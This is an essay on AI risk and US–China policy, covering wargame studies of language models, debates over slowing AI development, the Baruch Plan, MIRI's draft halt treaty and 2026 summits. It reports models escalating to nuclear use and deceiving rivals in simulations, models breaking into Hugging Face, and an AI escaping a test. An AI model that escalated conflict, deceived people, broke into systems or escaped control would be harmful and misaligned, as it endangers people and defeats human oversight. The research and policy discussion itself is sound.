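In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how AI behaves when it makes such decisions itself. They had a language model play eight fictional countries over 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models and three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

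All five models sometimes escalated, often suddenly, and they tended to build up arms even when the game began calmly. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified using nuclear weapons mainly by saying that it had them. Developers have retired or replaced all of these models, so the exact results are weak evidence about current systems.

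In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts played a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams playing the same game. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices. A commander who asked such a model how a particular enemy would react might get a prediction of how an average player would react.

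Newer models reason much better, but they have not proved more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models predicted each other's moves, deceived each other and considered their own reputations. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end, but escalated sharply when it knew a game was about to end.

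The ladder in Payne's study offered many nuclear options, which may have made them seem normal, and no human experts played the same games for comparison. Losing a simulated city also had no real consequences for the models. The 95 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of what AI would do in a real crisis, where people would in any case make the final decision on nuclear weapons.

The results still bear on the dispute between Kreps and Brundage. Kreps hopes that an AI that understands an adversary will help avoid war, but Payne's models understood their opponents fairly well and escalated anyway. The effect of the deadline is more worrying for a military in a hurry, because a test without time pressure would have made GPT-5.2 look cautious, and a real crisis is likely to come with a deadline.

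## Slowing down from a lead or by agreement

People who want human-level AI to arrive more slowly disagree about how to do this with a rival close behind. Some want the United States to build a secure lead over China and use part of it for safety work. Others want both countries to accept a limit and let inspectors check that each is keeping to it. The choice depends largely on how long safety work will take, because a lead can give researchers months, while an agreement that held could give them years.

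### What a lead can buy

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether superintelligence goes well, since a country only two months ahead would have no margin for safety. He wants American laboratories to guard their models and research far more closely, because a theft could end the lead at once. Once China could see that it was going to lose, he would have the United States offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for giving up the race.

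Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow down sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the models that broke into Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
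- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should keep its export controls while it seeks to coordinate with China.

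Both versions assume that the United States can keep or widen its lead, that it will use that lead to slow down, that the time gained will be enough to make AI safe, and that China will not respond by rushing or attacking.

If a leader slows down while its rival continues at full speed, it can delay by no more than the length of its lead before the rival catches up, however it spreads the slowdown. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead. If it slows to half speed, the rival catches up after 16 months, by which time the leader is eight months behind its old schedule. If it slows to a quarter of full speed, the rival catches up in under 11 months, and the leader is again eight months behind schedule.

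Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the United States used its whole lead to slow down, it would gain at most one year, the low end of what he hopes for.

The United States could gain more time if China slowed down too. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its normal speed and the United States moved at half speed, the same eight-month lead would last 32 months and American progress would be delayed by 16 months. Export controls and better security are meant to slow China in this way. Chinese developers would also have less to distil if American models improved more slowly. This is the best argument that the United States could slow down without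 being overtaken, but nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The clearest test of whether a leader will use its lead to slow down came on 30 November 2026. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment projects.

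Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimates the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic may release a product six weeks later while its researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so much of the progress towards dangerous AI continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

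Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, in order to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow. The project's model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
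|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are uncertain and fairly generous, since the figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months after every new model.

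The number of days of delay is an incomplete measure of what Anthropic did. Better security protects the lead by making the weights harder to steal, and 100 more people working on alignment could matter more than two extra days. The episode is good evidence that a leading company will give up some commercial advantage for safety. But Anthropic was using its own small lead over other American companies, and if it slows down alone for long, one of them will move ahead.

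*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

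The US government has shown less interest. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), its terms for technology leaders at a White House meeting in September were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The atomic bomb is also a discouraging precedent. By late 1944 the United States knew that it had no German rival in the race to build one, but it did not slow down.

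### Is a year enough?

Amodei argues that extra time is much more useful now than it would have been in 2023. Models at that time could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so there was little to study. Researchers can now study how alignment fails in practice in today's models. He believes people can build AI safely, and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

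Lifland doubts a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if companies use AI to speed up safety research, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

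If alignment takes as long as Amodei expects, the United States could cover most of that time with its lead and some restrictions on China. If it takes as long as Lifland expects, the United States needs China's cooperation. Nobody can yet say which estimate is right, because researchers have no agreed way to test whether a system more capable than themselves is aligned. This uncertainty favours planning for Lifland's longer estimate, because a country that plans for one year but needs five will use up its lead before solving the problem.

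### How China might respond

The argument also assumes that China will let the United States pull ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make them irrelevant.

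The Chinese government could not easily tell whether the United States meant to use its lead for safety or for domination. Either way, it would see tighter export controls, better guarded laboratories and American leaders saying that China must not build human-level AI first. An American slowdown would reassure China only if China could observe it. Otherwise, China would have the same reasons to hurry or attack as in any other race, and a larger American lead would strengthen those reasons.

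The evaluators Amodei describes could help verify a commitment to slow down, and he calls their access the key step. But Anthropic admitted them voluntarily, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American group that reports on an American company. It would want its own inspectors or a neutral body, and either would require an agreement.

Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal from a position of strength faces the commitment problem that Fearon describes. China would have to give up its programme in return for benefits that the United States could later withhold. The offer would be more believable if it came early, while China could still leave the deal and resume the race.

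### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach a similar agreement on nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful.

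Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding punishments that no Security Council member could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the details of inspection would be settled later. The veto would remain.

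Each plan would have left the other side exposed partway through. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project. During the negotiations, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and in December the first Soviet reactor began operating. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

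Dividing a deal into small, matched steps reduces the trust it requires, although it takes longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a completed deal is worth 6 to each side, but a side that disarms first loses 10 if the other then cheats. It should go first only if it thinks the other is more than 62.5 percent likely to follow. If the two sides instead divide the deal into ten steps, so that neither risks more than 1 at a time, each should be willing to begin if it thinks the other is just over 14 percent likely to see the deal through.

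Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin badly wanted a bomb, and Truman did not want to give his up until he was sure that nobody else could build one. The United States and China are closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, so neither would have to give up a monopoly. But a freeze would preserve the American lead, and China would want something in return for accepting second place.

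### A draft agreement to halt

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable AI until people could continue it safely. Existing AI would remain in use.

Under the draft, no one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or refine an existing one with more than 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 20 times the training limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need oversight. The draft also bans research that would make superintelligence easier to build or cheating harder to detect.

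**Chips.** Countries would register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it into a data centre that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors would also watch the factories that make new chips. An unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, much as an unlicensed uranium plant would have been under the 1946 plan.

Inspectors would check that registered chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. They could visit sites, measure power use and data traffic, and rerun samples of the computation. Spies and whistleblowers would supplement the inspections.

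**Breakout.** A country that broke the rules or refused to join would face growing pressure, starting with measures such as sanctions. Members could eventually disable its hardware by sabotage or force.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. An H100 can sustain very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need about a month. Inspectors therefore cannot ignore even medium-sized clusters.

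### Hidden computing

A country could fail to declare some of its chips. Millions are already in use, smugglers have moved some across borders, and China makes its own. If a country with a million H100s hid 1 percent of them, the 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in three days.

The reply is that breaking the limit would not by itself produce superintelligence. The same 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, only about five times the computation used to train GPT-4. The limit is set low so that inspectors have time to discover cheating before it becomes dangerous. A larger hidden project would be faster but easier to find, since 100,000 H100s with their cooling use well over 100 megawatts. A country could still divide the chips among many small sites, which would slow its work but might not stop it.

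This reply is strong for new chips, because very few factories can make the best ones, but weaker for chips already sold. The longer governments wait to start keeping records, the more unrecorded chips there will be. They could start now, before they have agreed on any limit.

### Better algorithms

As researchers find more efficient methods, a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable AI. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would after three years match one that took more than 2 × 10²⁵ at the start, about the scale of GPT-4. After six years, it would match one that took about 5 × 10²⁶.

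MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting the research and allowing inspectors to lower the limits. The cap would also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers usually need large experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale. But inspectors cannot observe ideas as easily as chips, and a ban on publishing or testing certain kinds of computer science would be much harder to define than a ban on large clusters.

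The objection has become stronger since MIRI published the draft, because if a halt left today's models running, a party that cheated could use them to do the work of a large research staff. MIRI's team conceded that further advances could weaken its plan. The plan would now probably have to restrict the use of existing models, which would burden companies and the public far more than a ban on new ones.

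### Enforcement

No one can safely punish the United States or China by force, since both have nuclear weapons. The last steps of MIRI's plan therefore carry the same risk of war as sabotage without an agreement. Inspections would at least make mistakes less likely, because they would give a government better evidence than a spy's guess.

The threat to resume development may be more useful than the threat of force. If China cheated for four months before inspectors caught it, and the United States needed two more months to restart, China would have a six-month head start, about the size of the American lead now. Both countries would be racing again, but safety researchers would have had the years of the halt to do their work. This argument fails if a secret project could reach a decisive advantage in those six months, so a halt would be safest if it began while AI was still well short of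 that point.

Arms control offers some encouragement. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories for years. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

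According to formal models of a moratorium, the US and Chinese governments might both want a halt if they feared a disaster enough. Neither is negotiating one now. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation, a more modest step, may be a good place to start. The United States could then test its inspection methods at home before offering them to China.

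### Three summits in 2026

The two presidents met in May, September and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. They have promised to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit or slow AI development.

Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue after Trump's visit (Elmgren and Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*). The two governments had last held official talks in May 2024. Both described those talks as constructive and said they wanted to continue (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*), but more than two years passed without another round.

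Each side issued its own text after the September summit in Washington, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the difference in names does not mean that the White House promised talks specifically about AI far beyond human ability.

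The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If an American AI escaped from a test, as happened in July, and broke into Chinese servers, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack. A quick warning from Washington would give them another explanation. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

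A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China-US Focus considers an AI hotline of questionable value because of such problems. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They conclude from military talks about safety at sea that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see some practical value in attending.

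Within a week of the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejects attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. That position would rule out an authority like the one in the Baruch Plan, though not a deal between two governments.

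The evidence about the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a television interview the day after the summit that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

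| Promise | Evidence for it | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue | Texts from both governments | Whether officials turn up |
| An incident channel | Texts from both governments | Whether someone answers, but not whether a state reports everything |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports | Nothing, until someone defines them |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account | Very little, since an outsider cannot see who or what chose a target |

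Officials have met at least once. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, describes AI talks between the two teams during trade consultations just before the September summit, and both official texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said on 11 November that the two countries had launched the new dialogue. It is unclear from his statement whether the promised November exchange took place.

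### Which links each approach would break

A secure lead would weaken the link between rivalry and haste in one country. An American government that felt safely ahead could spend more time on testing, and the race models support the idea that the larger a leader's lead, the more careful it can be. But an American lead would not slow China, which might cut corners to catch up. It would also strengthen two other branches of the pathway, because a larger lead brings one state closer to dominating the rest and gives its rival more reason to attack.

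A verified halt would act earlier in the pathway, by addressing the reasons for haste and hostility. Neither side could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so neither would need to hurry or strike first. A halt would not solve alignment, but it would give researchers more time to try. It would also create new dangers. A dispute over inspections could become a military crisis, and whoever controlled the inspectors and the registered chips would have great power over everyone else.

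The 2026 promises affect only a small part of the branch that leads to war. A working incident channel would make an accident less likely to be mistaken for an attack, and real human control over weapons would give people a chance to catch a false alarm. Neither promise gives a developer more time for safety work.

A verified limit would do more than slowing down from a lead, but it is much further from happening. The United States already has a lead, but at its current size it would allow a slowdown of a year at most. The United States could use that year to prepare for an agreement by registering chips, testing inspection methods on its own companies and letting Chinese observers see the results. If it uses the year only to extend its lead, China will have less reason to sign an agreement afterward.
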